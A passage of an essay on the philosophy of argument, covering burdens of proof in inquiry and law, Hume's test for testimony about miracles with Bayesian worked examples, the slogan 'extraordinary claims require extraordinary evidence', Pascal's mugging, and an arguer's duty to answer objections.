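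The presumption adds nothing to the evidence for a round Earth. It only means that Diane doesn't have to repeat that evidence each time someone objects. If Steve discredited the evidence, the presumption would no longer hold, and Diane would have to argue for a round Earth like anyone else.

### Are uneven burdens rare?

In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue that when people simply want the truth, everyone who takes a position should have to support it to the same standard. They reject the view, taught in many textbooks, that in almost any argument one side has to prove its case and the other wins by default if it fails. They think uneven burdens make sense mainly where people care more about something other than the truth. In a formal debate, a bad argument stands until the other team rebuts it, because the judges are comparing the teams' skill. A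 handyman should not climb a stranger's ladder until he has good reason to think it safe, because a fall would be much worse than leaving the gutters uncleaned.

Dare and Kingsbury give a medical example of the harm an uneven burden of proof can do. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was involved. Australia's gastroenterologists rejected only eight of the 67 studies submitted to their annual meeting, and Marshall's was one of them. In 1988 he and Warren compared antibiotics with the standard treatment in a double-blind trial, and the results clearly supported their view. The US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury blame doctors for treating the acid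 theory as the default and demanding too much evidence for the bacterial one.

They also report a critic's defense of the doctors. Drugs that reduced stomach acid healed about 95 percent of ulcers within several weeks and had few side effects, while the antibiotics had known side effects. The doctors may therefore have had the handyman's kind of reason to be cautious, based on patients' safety and not on which theory was true. That would justify continuing to prescribe the old drugs for a while, but not dismissing the bacterial theory.

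Dare and Kingsbury accept a few exceptions in which an uneven burden helps people find the truth. Taxpayers have to prove how much they earned, because they keep the records. A used-car buyer has to find out what is wrong with the car, even though the seller knows it better, because the seller has a motive to keep quiet.

Aijaz and colleagues think that Dare and Kingsbury are right about the burden of having evidence, and that the writers who see uneven burdens everywhere are right about the burden of presenting it. Attitudinal burdens are uneven only when one mistake would be worse than the other, as with the ladder. A driver who is late for an appointment and reaches a fork in the road needs no more evidence to go left than to go right, because either mistake would make her equally late. Dialectical burdens are often uneven even when people care only about the truth, because nobody has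 time to argue for everything. An astronomer who mentions in passing that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles need not repeat Newton's arguments, but anyone who denies it needs to give reasons.

Dare and Kingsbury similarly hold that both sides have the same burden, but that supporters of an established theory can meet it by pointing to evidence scientists have already gathered. In practice the two accounts hardly differ, and the distinction between having and presenting evidence helps identify what went wrong over ulcers. It was reasonable to ask Marshall and Warren to make their case first, but doctors were wrong to keep holding the bacterial theory to a higher standard than the acid theory after the two men had presented good evidence.

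### Must you defend whatever someone challenges?

The philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that a speaker must support any assertion that someone challenges, or else withdraw it. His opponents exempt some assertions, such as "I feel happy" or "The sky is blue by day", until the challenger gives evidence against them. Rescorla's rule seems too strict when a guest at a cocktail party tells a stranger his name and the stranger replies, "Justify your assertion." Rescorla answers that the guest may refuse to discuss it, just as he may refuse a game of chess without breaking the rules of chess. Aijaz and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether we say the guest may refuse or say he has no real burden.

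Rescorla's rule also seems to let a stubborn challenger keep asking "Why?" until the claimant runs out of answers. In *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, Rescorla argues that this is not a serious problem. He thinks some beliefs need no further support, even though every statement in a discussion is open to challenge. A parent who cannot answer a child's tenth "Why?" still has her evidence for her first statement.

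Rescorla wants the speaker and challenger to look for premises they both accept. *Foundations for nothing and facts for free?* (2011), a reply to him, discusses the risk of choosing reasons because a particular audience accepts them. The risk is greater for non-experts, because a claimant can persuade them with a popular but false premise that an expert would reject.

Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, finds that the existing arguments on both sides assume what they set out to prove, and asks instead which rule better serves philosophers' purposes. Rhode classified 110 articles by their main aim, one from each of 22 leading journals for every even-numbered year from 2006 to 2014. Of these, 105 aimed to persuade an opponent, three were inquiries meant to prove or disprove a hypothesis, and two were about what to do. Rhode concludes that philosophers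 should defend whatever others challenge, including their habit of using intuitions as evidence, because telling an opponent that a claim needs no defense is a poor way to persuade her of it.

Rhode classified all the articles alone and rechecked one in five, but the result is so lopsided that a few errors would not matter. However, the conclusion gives a claimant a reason to answer only if she wants to convince the challenger. Aijaz and colleagues discuss a story about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told him that he had written an essay showing that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did so himself, and the man called him a liar. Bystanders who want to know who is right can rely on Steuermann's authority, and he can ignore the man. But if he wants to change the man's mind, he has to offer some evidence, such as playing a piece from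 memory.

### Courts and private believers

A court has to decide even when the evidence is poor. As Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, it cannot end with a "maybe", because an accused person must be either punished or released. Gaskins, in a passage discussed in *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), points out that courts also know less than they could because they deliberately exclude self-serving statements, third-hand accounts and laypeople's guesses about technical matters. Burden-of-proof rules make up for this lack of information by settling in advance which side loses if neither proves its case.

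In criminal trials, the prosecution usually has the burden of proof. The burden can shift during the trial, as in Walton's example of a defendant who pleads insanity and then has to prove it. Courts also use presumptions, such as the rule that a person missing without word for more than seven years is presumed dead unless there is evidence that he is alive. The law also sets how strong the proof must be. Criminal courts in many countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only that the claim is more likely true than false, a standard called the balance of probabilities. Walton lists a third standard between the two, "clear and convincing evidence".

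The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then by the method that gave the warden his threshold for closing the path, the court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent, which matches the civil standard. Ross notes that judges in some surveys put reasonable doubt at roughly 90 percent, but asks what justifies so large a difference between the two mistakes. Acquitting the guilty does harm too. In England and Wales, fewer than 2 percent of complaints of sexual offenses lead to a conviction, and the high standard of proof may be part of the reason.

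A verdict of not guilty does not mean that the court believes the accused is innocent. Dare and Kingsbury describe the case of Chris Fowlie, a campaigner for marijuana law reform in New Zealand. Police found marijuana in his pocket, but the judge ruled that the search had been unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. The dismissal did not require anyone to believe that he had no marijuana. Similarly, a juror who is 80 percent sure that a defendant is guilty should vote to acquit, and she can do so without changing her mind.

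A private believer rarely has to decide whether a claim is true. If a claimant fails to support her claim, the hearer can suspend judgment, but her failure alone doesn't justify concluding that the claim is false. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) looked for a rule that philosophers could borrow from the law. He considered assigning the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it, or by the consequences of error, and concluded that none of these rules helps. His conclusion is bad news for philosophers who hoped such a rule would settle old questions, but a hearer who can leave a question open doesn't need one.

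A hearer who has to act before he can check a claim can do so without believing it, like the warden who closes the path or, in Walton's example, a man who handles a gun as if it were loaded. Someone who simply has no opinion owes no evidence, but on Aijaz and colleagues' account, a hearer who holds that nobody should have an opinion has taken a position and needs evidence for it.

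## How much evidence does an extraordinary claim need?

The claim that Russell's teapot exists needs evidence because it is so improbable to begin with. Many people apply a slogan to such claims, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized it in *Broca's Brain* (1979), while discussing levitation, alien spacecraft and the claim that razor blades stay sharp inside pyramids. McMahon, in *Carl Sagan was wrong*, thinks Sagan probably borrowed it from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who helped him found a committee to investigate paranormal claims. Truzzi wrote in 1975 that "an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof".

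Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the principle to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. The clergyman Arthur Sykes asked for "extraordinary proof" in 1740, eight years before Hume published "Of Miracles". In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proofs it needs. The principle doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, but Hume had proposed a test, and his critics worked out where it goes wrong.

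### Hume's test

Hume says that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event it reports. When someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the speaker is lying or mistaken, or that the dead man rose. He weighs "the one miracle against the other" and rejects the greater one.

Hume's test is that the probability that a report of this kind is false, *f*, must be smaller than the prior probability of the event, *m*. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, derives this test for a source that is equally likely to err whether or not the event happened. The probability that the event happens and the source reports it is *m*(1 − *f*), and the probability that it doesn't happen but the source reports it anyway is (1 − *m*)*f*. The report is more likely true than false when the first probability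 is larger, which is the case exactly when *m* is greater than *f*.

Millican's example is a disease that affects one person in a million and a test that is wrong once in a thousand times. If a billion people took it, 999 of the 1,000 people with the disease would test positive, and so would 999,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of being ill, though most people would think she was almost certainly ill. Psychologists call this mistake the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with warning against it more than two centuries before they named it.

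### Price's lottery

Richard Price, the minister who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes died, thought that Hume's test would make us reject things we rightly believe every day. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Price used Bayes's results against Hume in his *Four Dissertations* of 1767. One of his examples was a lottery.

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper that names the winner correctly 99 percent of the time reports that ticket 412,807 won. The ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the paper has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong. By Hume's test, the ticket's owner should disbelieve the report. The same would be true whichever ticket the paper named, even though 99 percent of its reports are correct.

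The mistake is in the chance of a false report. The probability that ticket 412,807 wins and the paper reports it correctly is 0.000001 × 0.99, or 99 in 100 million. The paper names that ticket falsely only if another ticket wins (probability 0.999999), the paper makes an error (0.01), and the error produces this number out of the 999,999 wrong ones it could have printed. If all the wrong numbers are equally likely, the probability of this false report is 1 in 100 million. A true report is 99 times as probable as a false one, so the owner should be 99 percent confident.

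Now suppose the paper's errors all go the same way. A village newspaper reports that the statue in the square wept last night, an event with a prior of one in a million. On nights when the statue stays dry, the paper reports tears 1 percent of the time. The probability that the statue wept and the paper reported it is at most one in a million, while the probability of a false report is about one in a hundred, so the reader's credence should be about 1 in 10,000. The weeping is as improbable as the ticket's win, and the paper errs 1 percent of the time in both cases.

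The two cases differ in how easily the report could arise if the claim were false. The lottery report is much stronger evidence than it looks. Its likelihood ratio is about 99 million, because the paper would hardly ever print that particular number if another ticket had won. The ratio for the weeping statue report is no more than 100.

Laplace worked through both kinds of case, as documents collected in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* show. A witness who lies one time in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn holding a thousand numbers. If he has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the hearer should be 90 percent confident that the report is true. If he has bet on 79, and one in nine of his lies would name it, that confidence should fall to 7.5 percent. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and he reports that the white one was drawn, it should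 fall below 1 percent, because a liar who saw a black ball can only say it was white.

Price knew that motive mattered. He imagined a group of people who bet that a particular number would come up first in a lottery. If someone who knew of the bet told them it had, they would doubt him, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet. Price was wrong, though, to treat motive as the only thing that matters. He said that if an honest witness errs one time in ten, anything he reports has a nine in ten chance of being true, even that the single black ball was drawn from a heap of white ones. Earman shows that if an honest witness mistakes the color of one ball in ten, his report that the only white ball among a thousand was drawn has just a 1 in 112 chance of being right.

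Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, repairs Hume's test by comparing how likely the event is with how likely a false report of that very event is. This version gives the right answer for the lottery and the statue. It also makes sense of two examples that Hume treated differently without clearly explaining why. Hume would believe that darkness covered the earth for eight days in 1600 if writers in every language agreed on it. He would not believe that Queen Elizabeth died and returned to the throne a month later, even if her doctors, the court and Parliament all said so. A court could fake a queen's death, but nobody could convince writers in every country that they had lived through eight days of darkness.

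### Earman's case against Hume

John Earman, a philosopher of science, thinks Hume's essay deserves almost none of its fame, partly because he finds the maxim trivial. If "the falsehood of the testimony" means the probability that the event didn't happen, given that the witness says it did, then the maxim means only that testimony makes a miracle credible when it makes the miracle more likely than not. George Campbell made the same complaint in 1762. Millican replies that Hume meant to weigh how reliable a kind of testimony is in general against how improbable the event is. I find Millican's reading closer to Hume's text, but it defends Hume only in part, because it makes the maxim give the wrong answer about the lottery.

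Earman also objects to Hume's claim that uniform experience amounts to a "proof" against a miracle. He takes this to mean a prior of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. In *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, Earman (1993) points out that scientists spend years and large sums looking for events nobody has ever observed, such as proton decay, which would make no sense if they gave such events no chance. Millican answers with a letter in which Hume says that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker, so Hume probably did not mean zero. The warning still matters to any hearer, because no evidence can persuade someone who sets a prior at zero.

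Hume's essay originally said that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to a probability". In the 1768 edition, he changed this to say that none ever had. Price's book had come out the year before, but Earman thinks it unclear whether Price prompted the change, since the first edition already qualified the claim in a footnote.

Earman doubts nearly all reports of miracles and alien visits, but he thinks someone has to examine each case because no single argument can dispose of them all. Charles Berlitz's book about mysterious disappearances in the Bermuda Triangle sold several million copies. Larry Kusche then went through the cases one by one and found, for instance, that the crew of another ship had watched one of the vanished vessels sink in a storm, but his book never became a bestseller.

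### A ceiling on testimony

Suppose a source reports a certain claim 1 percent of the time when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio of its report is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by 0.01. Since no probability is greater than 1, the ratio is at most 100, and by the odds rule the report can multiply the claim's odds by at most 100. The report can raise a claim with a prior of one in a million to only about 1 in 10,000, and a claim needs a prior of at least about 1 percent to reach even odds.

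Sincerity does not raise this ceiling. A completely honest witness whom a trick of the light would fool 1 percent of the time has the same ceiling as a sharp-eyed one who would lie 1 percent of the time. The honest witness's certainty doesn't help either, unless people who have been fooled are rarely so certain. A hearer who is satisfied that a speaker is sincere has ruled out lies, but the ceiling then depends on how often sincere people like him are wrong.

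Earman draws a similar conclusion from the urn. For any witness who might lie or misperceive, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word alone. The Romans had a saying about Cato, a politician famous for his honesty: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." It doesn't follow that some stories are too improbable to believe from any witness, since a more reliable one could, in principle, make them believable. To make a one-in-a-million claim more likely than not, a source must report it falsely less than once in a million times.

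The 1 percent has to be the rate at which the source falsely makes this particular claim. The newspaper in the lottery example erred 1 percent of the time, but it would name any given losing ticket only about once in 100 million draws, so its report could multiply the odds by at most 100 million.

A source can also lose credibility by telling too many improbable stories. The philosopher Robert Fogelin imagined a man called Henry who tells story after story about meeting celebrities, and argued that the low prior probability of such meetings is enough to make him unbelievable. McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, answers that Henry becomes unbelievable because he claims so many separate meetings. Suppose that one acquaintance in a hundred makes up such stories freely, while an honest one has a 1 in 20 chance of any particular meeting. After one story, the odds are about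 5 to 1 that Henry is honest (0.99 × 1/20 against 0.01). After three, they are about 80 to 1 that he is making them up (0.01 against 0.99 × 1/8,000).

### When a second source helps

A second source raises the limit on how strongly testimony can support a claim if it is independent of the first, meaning that when the claim is false, an error by one source does not make the same error by the other more likely. If two independent sources each report a false claim 1 percent of the time, both will report it once in 10,000 times, so together they can multiply the claim's odds by at most 10,000. A third such source raises the limit to a million, which could bring a one-in-a-million claim to about even odds.

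The gain mostly disappears if the second source tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. If it repeats half of them, both sources report a false claim 1 time in 200, and the ceiling is only 200. If it always copies the first source, the ceiling stays at 100.

Earman applies this to people who say that aliens abducted them. Many of them draw similar captors and describe similar medical examinations, which he takes as a sign that they have seen the same films and television programs. He adds that keeping witnesses apart and away from the media would not be enough if human brains tend to produce experiences like these on their own. Even hundreds of millions of such reports would not sway him, but pieces of a flying saucer would. Dreams and television can lead people to tell matching stories, so those stories are weaker evidence than debris, which neither could produce.

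### When making the claim is evidence

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that when someone makes an extraordinary claim, that alone can be extraordinary evidence for it, because people so rarely make such claims when they are false.

Suppose a sober neighbor tells you one morning that his kitchen ceiling has just fallen in. The chance of that on any given morning might be 1 in 100,000. If it happened, he would tell you perhaps half the time. If it didn't, he would say it had perhaps once in 10 million mornings, since he would have no reason to invent it and could hardly be mistaken. A true report is then about 50 times as probable as a false one, so you should believe him without asking for more evidence. Price similarly wrote that even slight testimony often overcomes enormous improbability.

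Hanson's argument works only if people seldom make the claim falsely, but some strange claims are common. By Hanson's count, people have reported more than 100,000 UFO sightings since 1940. He considers about 5 percent hard to explain, given the witnesses or physical evidence, and guesses that at least a thousand of those involve astonishing abilities. He concludes that secret groups on Earth or beyond it deserve substantial weight as the explanation for some of them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects in *Epistemics* that the usual explanation is error, as it is for ghosts and Bigfoot, and that Hanson gives little reason to dismiss it beyond saying that the errors would have to be close to gross incompetence.

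Thorstad is right that Hanson's argument lacks an estimate of how many impressive reports there would be if nobody had secret technology. Hanson needs one to count the reports as evidence of such technology, because anyone who keeps the most impressive 5 percent of 100,000 mistaken reports will have 5,000 impressive reports. He says that the best evidence for ghosts looks much worse to him, but he gives no such estimate for ghosts either.

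### What makes a claim extraordinary?

Truzzi said that a claim is extraordinary if it is unexpected, and admitted that what people expect depends on their experience. Deming thinks this makes the slogan nearly useless, since people can call any idea that surprises them extraordinary. He finds a stricter definition in Hume, under which a claim is extraordinary only if a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts it. The claim that a piece of lead will hang in the air when released is extraordinary because people have watched lead fall countless times. Being new doesn't make a claim extraordinary under this definition. Before the first airplane, no one had seen a heavy machine fly, but people also hadn't watched machines with wings and engines fail to fly countless times.

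Deming's distinction is useful, but he applies it too strictly. He holds that the contrary evidence must come from exactly the same circumstances. For example, he says a claim of cold fusion (a nuclear reaction that would release heat near room temperature) is no longer extraordinary if even one detail of the apparatus differs from those in earlier failed attempts. By that standard, the claim that lead floats in a new kind of box would be ordinary if no one had tested lead in that box before. Physicists expect lead to fall there too, because they have good reason to think the box makes no difference.

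He is also wrong to say that if people have seen lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one observations of floating lead to establish the opposite. People who had seen a million white swans would need only one black swan to learn that not all swans are white, if they could examine it closely enough to rule out paint. A hundred thousand blurry photographs of the same bird would be weaker evidence.

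Weinberg, in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?*, takes "extraordinary" to mean implausible, that is, having a low prior probability. He imagines a world where aliens cause 2 percent of an employee's delays and traffic causes the rest. The employee, Homer, gives the true reason for being late 95 percent of the time. He is almost always right when he blames traffic, but only 28 percent of the time when he blames aliens, because false reports of aliens outnumber true ones, as false reports did in the warbler example.

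McMahon objects that some extraordinary claims need only ordinary evidence. He says that with nearly every breath, you probably inhale a molecule or so from Julius Caesar's last one. This follows from simple arithmetic. A breath contains about ten thousand billion billion molecules, the atmosphere holds about that many breaths, and the air has had two thousand years to mix. The example counts against Truzzi's definition because the claim surprises people. It doesn't count against Weinberg's, because the claim was never improbable to anyone who knew those numbers, and a listener's surprise was a poor guide to its prior probability.

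### Does the slogan protect orthodoxy?

Deming mainly objects that people use the slogan to dismiss anomalies (observations that don't fit accepted theory), which slows science. In 2007, a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid hit North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cold period called the Younger Dryas. They pointed to layers of that age containing iridium, tiny glass and carbon spheres, and signs of widespread fires. The next year, two critics called this an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence and warned that spectacular stories damage science's credibility. Deming thinks the evidence was already substantial. He also cites the complaint that scientists are too easy on ordinary claims. When researchers repeated a set of psychology experiments, fewer than half of the original effects fell within the range the new results supported.

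The rule concerns how confident to be in a claim, so people can still investigate one they think is probably false. A 1 percent chance of an important discovery can justify a year's work. Sagan held that scientists should investigate extraordinary claims and judge each case on its merits. He organized scientific meetings on UFOs and thought that reincarnation deserved further research.

That answers the complaint about the rule, but Deming is right that people often misuse it. Calling a claim extraordinary is itself a claim, and whoever makes it owes the same support as anyone else. A critic of the impact theory should be able to say why such an impact is improbable and how else the iridium and the spheres could have got there. If volcanoes or ordinary dust from space often leave layers like these, the evidence is weak, and the critic can say so without the slogan.

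### Taking a prior from past claims

A non-expert usually can't estimate a claim's prior probability from its content, but she may be able to count how often similar claims have turned out to be true. Claimed solutions to P versus NP are an unusually clear example. The problem asks whether every question whose answers a computer can check quickly is also one that a computer can answer quickly. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of claimed solutions, which had 116 entries by 2016. In 61 of them, the claimant concluded that the answer was yes, and in 49 that it was no. The other six reached different conclusions, such as that nobody can prove it either way. None of them solved the problem, which is still open. At least 49 had to be wrong whatever the answer is, because yes and no can't both be correct.

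Zero successes in 116 attempts doesn't justify a prior of zero. Bayes's own method, as Earman describes it, implies that after *n* failures in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). Here that chance is 1 in 118, or a little under 1 percent. Suppose someone announces a new proof and specialists study it for a month without finding a mistake. If they would find the mistake in 95 percent of wrong proofs within that time, and never report one in a correct proof, the likelihood ratio is 20. A non-expert's credence that the proof is correct should then rise to about 15 percent.

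This figure applies to the proof, not its conclusion. Most complexity theorists think that P does not equal NP. A failed proof of that gives them little reason to change their minds, just as a bad argument that the Earth is round gives nobody a reason to think it is flat.

The count also depends on which claims we treat as similar. Amateurs wrote many of the papers on Woeginger's list, and a proof by an established specialist surely deserves a higher prior than one by someone who has never published on the subject. Earman raises the same difficulty about witnesses to miracles. Religious enthusiasts may often be deceived, but a group determined to keep false miracles out of its records might seldom be. A narrower group has a more relevant record but gives us fewer cases to count.

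The list also cannot show that no proof will ever succeed. Every attempt on an unsolved problem has failed, because a success would have solved it. This was true of the Riemann hypothesis until November 2026, when a proof checked by computer settled it. A fairer estimate of an attempt's chance of success would include solved problems and count all the failed attempts before each solution.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

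The warden thought the bird was probably absent but closed the path anyway, because the harm would be ten times as great if he was wrong. The same calculation gives strange results when the stakes are enormous. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the reward until it outweighs Pascal's doubts, and Pascal hands over the wallet. The name comes from an earlier puzzle by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

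Laplace had already suggested an answer in his reply to Pascal's own argument for religious belief. He imagined witnesses who say that God has promised a vast number of happy lives to people who obey a certain rule. He compared them to someone who gains by reporting that the highest number was drawn from an urn. A liar would tend to choose the largest number, so the size of the promise is itself a reason for doubt.

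Suppose the witness lies one time in ten, and half of those lies name the largest number available. If the urn holds *N* equally likely numbers and the witness reports the highest, the probability that it was really drawn is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05(*N* − 1)). By the same formula, a promise of 100 lives has a probability of about 15 percent and is worth about 15 lives on average. A promise of a million lives has a probability of about 1 in 56,000 and is worth about 18, and no promise is worth more than that. If the witness tells the truth only one time in a million, which is probably still too high for a mugger, the limit is two-millionths of a life. That is about an hour and a half out of eighty years, so Pascal can reasonably keep his wallet.

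This works because the prior falls as fast as the promise grows. Yudkowsky worried that it might not, since a short phrase can describe an unimaginably large number, and people often treat claims with short descriptions as more probable. Hanson suggested a reason it should fall when the claim is that one person's choice will decide the fate of a vast number of others. Few people can be in that position, so the chance of being one of them shrinks as the number grows. His argument doesn't cover promises of extra life for Pascal himself, but Pascal has a simpler reason to refuse. The mugger's words give him hardly any evidence that paying is more likely than refusing to bring the reward, and without such evidence, the size of the reward doesn't favor either choice.

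Thorstad applies Sagan's rule to claims with stakes nearly as large. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, often say that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or permanent collapse, and that this risk may soon fall by many orders of magnitude. If both are true, reducing the risk now would protect an enormous number of future people. Thorstad replies that it isn't enough for such claims to be physically possible, consistent with the evidence, or supported by a few suggestive considerations.

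Thorstad illustrates the problem using Yudkowsky's claim that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky, who is not an economist, relied on economics blogs and said events had proved him right when the bank changed its policy in 2013 and the economy grew by 2.3 percent. Thorstad cites an analysis by Matthew Barnett, who put that year's growth at about 2 percent and saw no clear change in the trend after the bank's new governor took over. Even Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog Yudkowsky had relied on, thought the policy change helped but "trillions" seemed excessive.

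The criticism is fair, and it barely depends on whether the claim was extraordinary. Growth of about 2 percent would have been nearly as likely if the new policy had done nothing, so it was weak evidence even for someone who already thought central banks often make large mistakes.

Applying the rule to extinction is harder, because nobody has a list of past civilizations to count. Thorstad starts from what most observers regard as extraordinary, the kind of standard Deming criticized in Truzzi. Some of the claims he mentions are easier to check, such as ambitious expectations about artificial intelligence, which has advanced so quickly since 2023 that many of them no longer seem extraordinary. People who say that extinction is likely need evidence that would be surprising if the risk were small. People who ask only for precautions can rely on a much lower probability, as the warden did, but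 they still need some evidence that the danger is real and the precautions would reduce it.

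## When must a claimant answer an objection?

A claimant who has given good evidence has met her burden of proof, but a hearer may still object to the evidence or to what she concludes from it. Ralph Johnson, who helped to found informal logic, the study of everyday argument, holds in *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations* (1999) that the arguer must also deal with the objections people raise and the rival positions they defend. He calls this part of an argument the "dialectical tier" and treats the reasons and conclusion as only the core. Logic textbooks, by contrast, usually define an argument as a group of statements in which some support another, which suggests that an arguer has finished once she has given her reasons.

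Johnson's main reason for requiring arguers to answer objections is that people argue to persuade others, by reasoning, about matters in dispute. A rational audience knows that objections exist and rightly withholds its agreement until it hears how the arguer handles them. Johnson adds that an arguer has to appear rational as well as be rational. Someone who ignores an objection for a good private reason will still look as if she is dodging it. Appearances matter even to non-experts who only want the truth, because they often have little else to go on.

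Johnson uses the philosopher John Searle as an example of how not to behave. Searle developed the theory of speech acts, which says that utterances have "illocutionary forces", meaning that in saying something a speaker also does something, such as promise, warn or marry. In 1964, L. Jonathan Cohen argued at length that there are no such forces, because the ordinary notions of meaning and implication already explain what they were supposed to explain. Searle responded four years later in a footnote that Cohen's conclusion "seems unwarranted", without giving a reason. When a former student of Johnson's asked Searle about it by email, he wrote that the article had not been worth answering directly, and that if he answered everyone who objected to his views, he "would have time for nothing else".

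Johnson's example of the other extreme is Descartes, who replied to seven sets of objections to his *Meditations*. One set fills about 70 pages in an English edition. Johnson thinks the right amount of replying lies between the two extremes.

### Does the demand ever end?

The philosopher Trudy Govier found Johnson's idea sensible but saw two problems with it. The first is that nobody can answer every objection, so the theory has to specify which ones matter. The second is a regress. If an argument is incomplete until it deals with objections, then each reply, being an argument, is incomplete until it deals with objections to it, and so on. Govier said the tier would turn into "a staircase that mounts forever", and no arguer could ever finish.

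Johnson answers the problem of selection by separating building a case from revising it. While building her case, an arguer has to anticipate objections, and she can't anticipate them all. She should address the standard ones that anyone familiar with the subject will have in mind, as well as any serious one that only she knows about. Bertrand Russell said that a criticism by Wittgenstein of his theory of judgment had "paralyzed" him, and Johnson thinks an arguer in that position must admit the difficulty even if the public has never heard of it.

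Once an argument is public, the claimant faces objections that people have actually made. If two critics make the same objection, one reply will do for both. Johnson says the claimant has to answer an objection only if it is serious, meaning that the critic has supported it with reasoning, it appears to show the argument is wrong, and it attacks a premise the argument depends on. Cohen's objection to Searle meets all three conditions.

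Johnson (2006), in *Responding To Objections*, gives a better test of an objection's strength, which is how much the argument must change to survive it. A novelist had called the Canadian city of Windsor grimy. A senator replied that it had one of the best flower parks in Canada, fine schools, and hard-working and tolerant people. If someone objects that the park mostly grows roses, the senator can say "rose garden" and keep the rest of his argument. If someone shows that the schools are below standard, he has to drop a premise, so that objection is strong. By the same test, the strongest objection may be one that Johnson doesn't discuss. A city can have good schools and tolerant people and still be grimy, so the senator would be left with little more than the flower park to support his reply.

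Johnson's reply to the regress is less convincing. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, Johnson (2002) says he meant only that the fullest examples of argument have a dialectical tier, not that every argument needs one. But as his colleague Hans Hansen pointed out, the regress would still arise in those cases, and Johnson doesn't answer this point. He also says that whatever keeps people from having to defend every premise without end will also end the series of replies.

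His separation of building from revising suggests a better answer. An arguer has to answer the serious objections that people make, but she doesn't have to write out replies to her replies in advance. Critics can point out any flaws they see in her replies, and they run out of objections when they see no more. In principle a new objection could come at any time, but that means only that she may have more work to do one day, as a scientist does when new data come in.

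### A good case

Govier proposed a weaker standard, the Good Case, which requires a cogent main argument and cogent answers to some objections and alternative positions. An Exhaustive Case would answer all of them. Govier left open which ones an arguer has to answer and whether even a Good Case might go on indefinitely.

Kauffeld (1998), in *The Good Case For Practical Propositions*, argues that someone who proposes that a group do something is asking for other people's time and attention, and in return commits herself to answering their doubts. She must answer an objection if someone has raised it and it is worth considering. If she thinks it isn't worth considering, she must say why.

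Kauffeld's example is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 letters that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed US Constitution. In the opening letter, Hamilton promised to try to answer every objection that seemed to have "any claim to your attention". The three men later dismissed some objections because they contradicted the facts, and others because safeguards made the feared danger very unlikely. They also dismissed many because the harm would occur only if some future Congress passed a particular law, and nobody could foresee whether it would. That last reason is weak, because it is fair to ask what a constitution would allow lawmakers to do even if nobody can predict what they will do. But the three men stated it openly, so readers could judge it, which they couldn't do with Searle's footnote.

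Kauffeld suggests that a Good Case may be the right ideal for practical decisions, though some theorists of argument regard it as a compromise that people accept when time is short. A group that tries to hear every conceivable objection will never act, because anyone can imagine a new way for a plan to go wrong, and the problem may get worse while people talk. Once the proposer has answered every objection that seems worth considering, she can ask opponents who want more discussion to justify the delay.

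### What critics owe

Most of this debate has focused on arguers, but *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) examines what their critics owe in return. In its example, Bruce says that nothing is living in a test tube because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether he is sure, and Bruce asks why she doubts it instead of answering right away. Van Laar and Krabbe think his question is fair, though he still owes her support for his statement. If Wilma says that his test might miss small amounts of phosphorus, he knows what to check, but if she says nothing, he has to guess what would satisfy her.

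How much Wilma owes Bruce depends on what she has done. If she merely doubts his statement, the rules don't require her to explain, although the discussion will go better if she does. If she says that the tube does contain phosphorus, she must defend that claim when asked. If she questions something they were both taking for granted, such as that life needs phosphorus, she must explain her doubt and show that reopening the matter is legitimate. Perhaps she has read that arsenic might do the same job. If she rejects the shared assumption and refuses to explain why, she commits what Van Laar and Krabbe call the Fallacy of Thwarting. Bruce, in turn, may not demand that Wilma prove there is phosphorus in the tube just because she asked whether he was sure.

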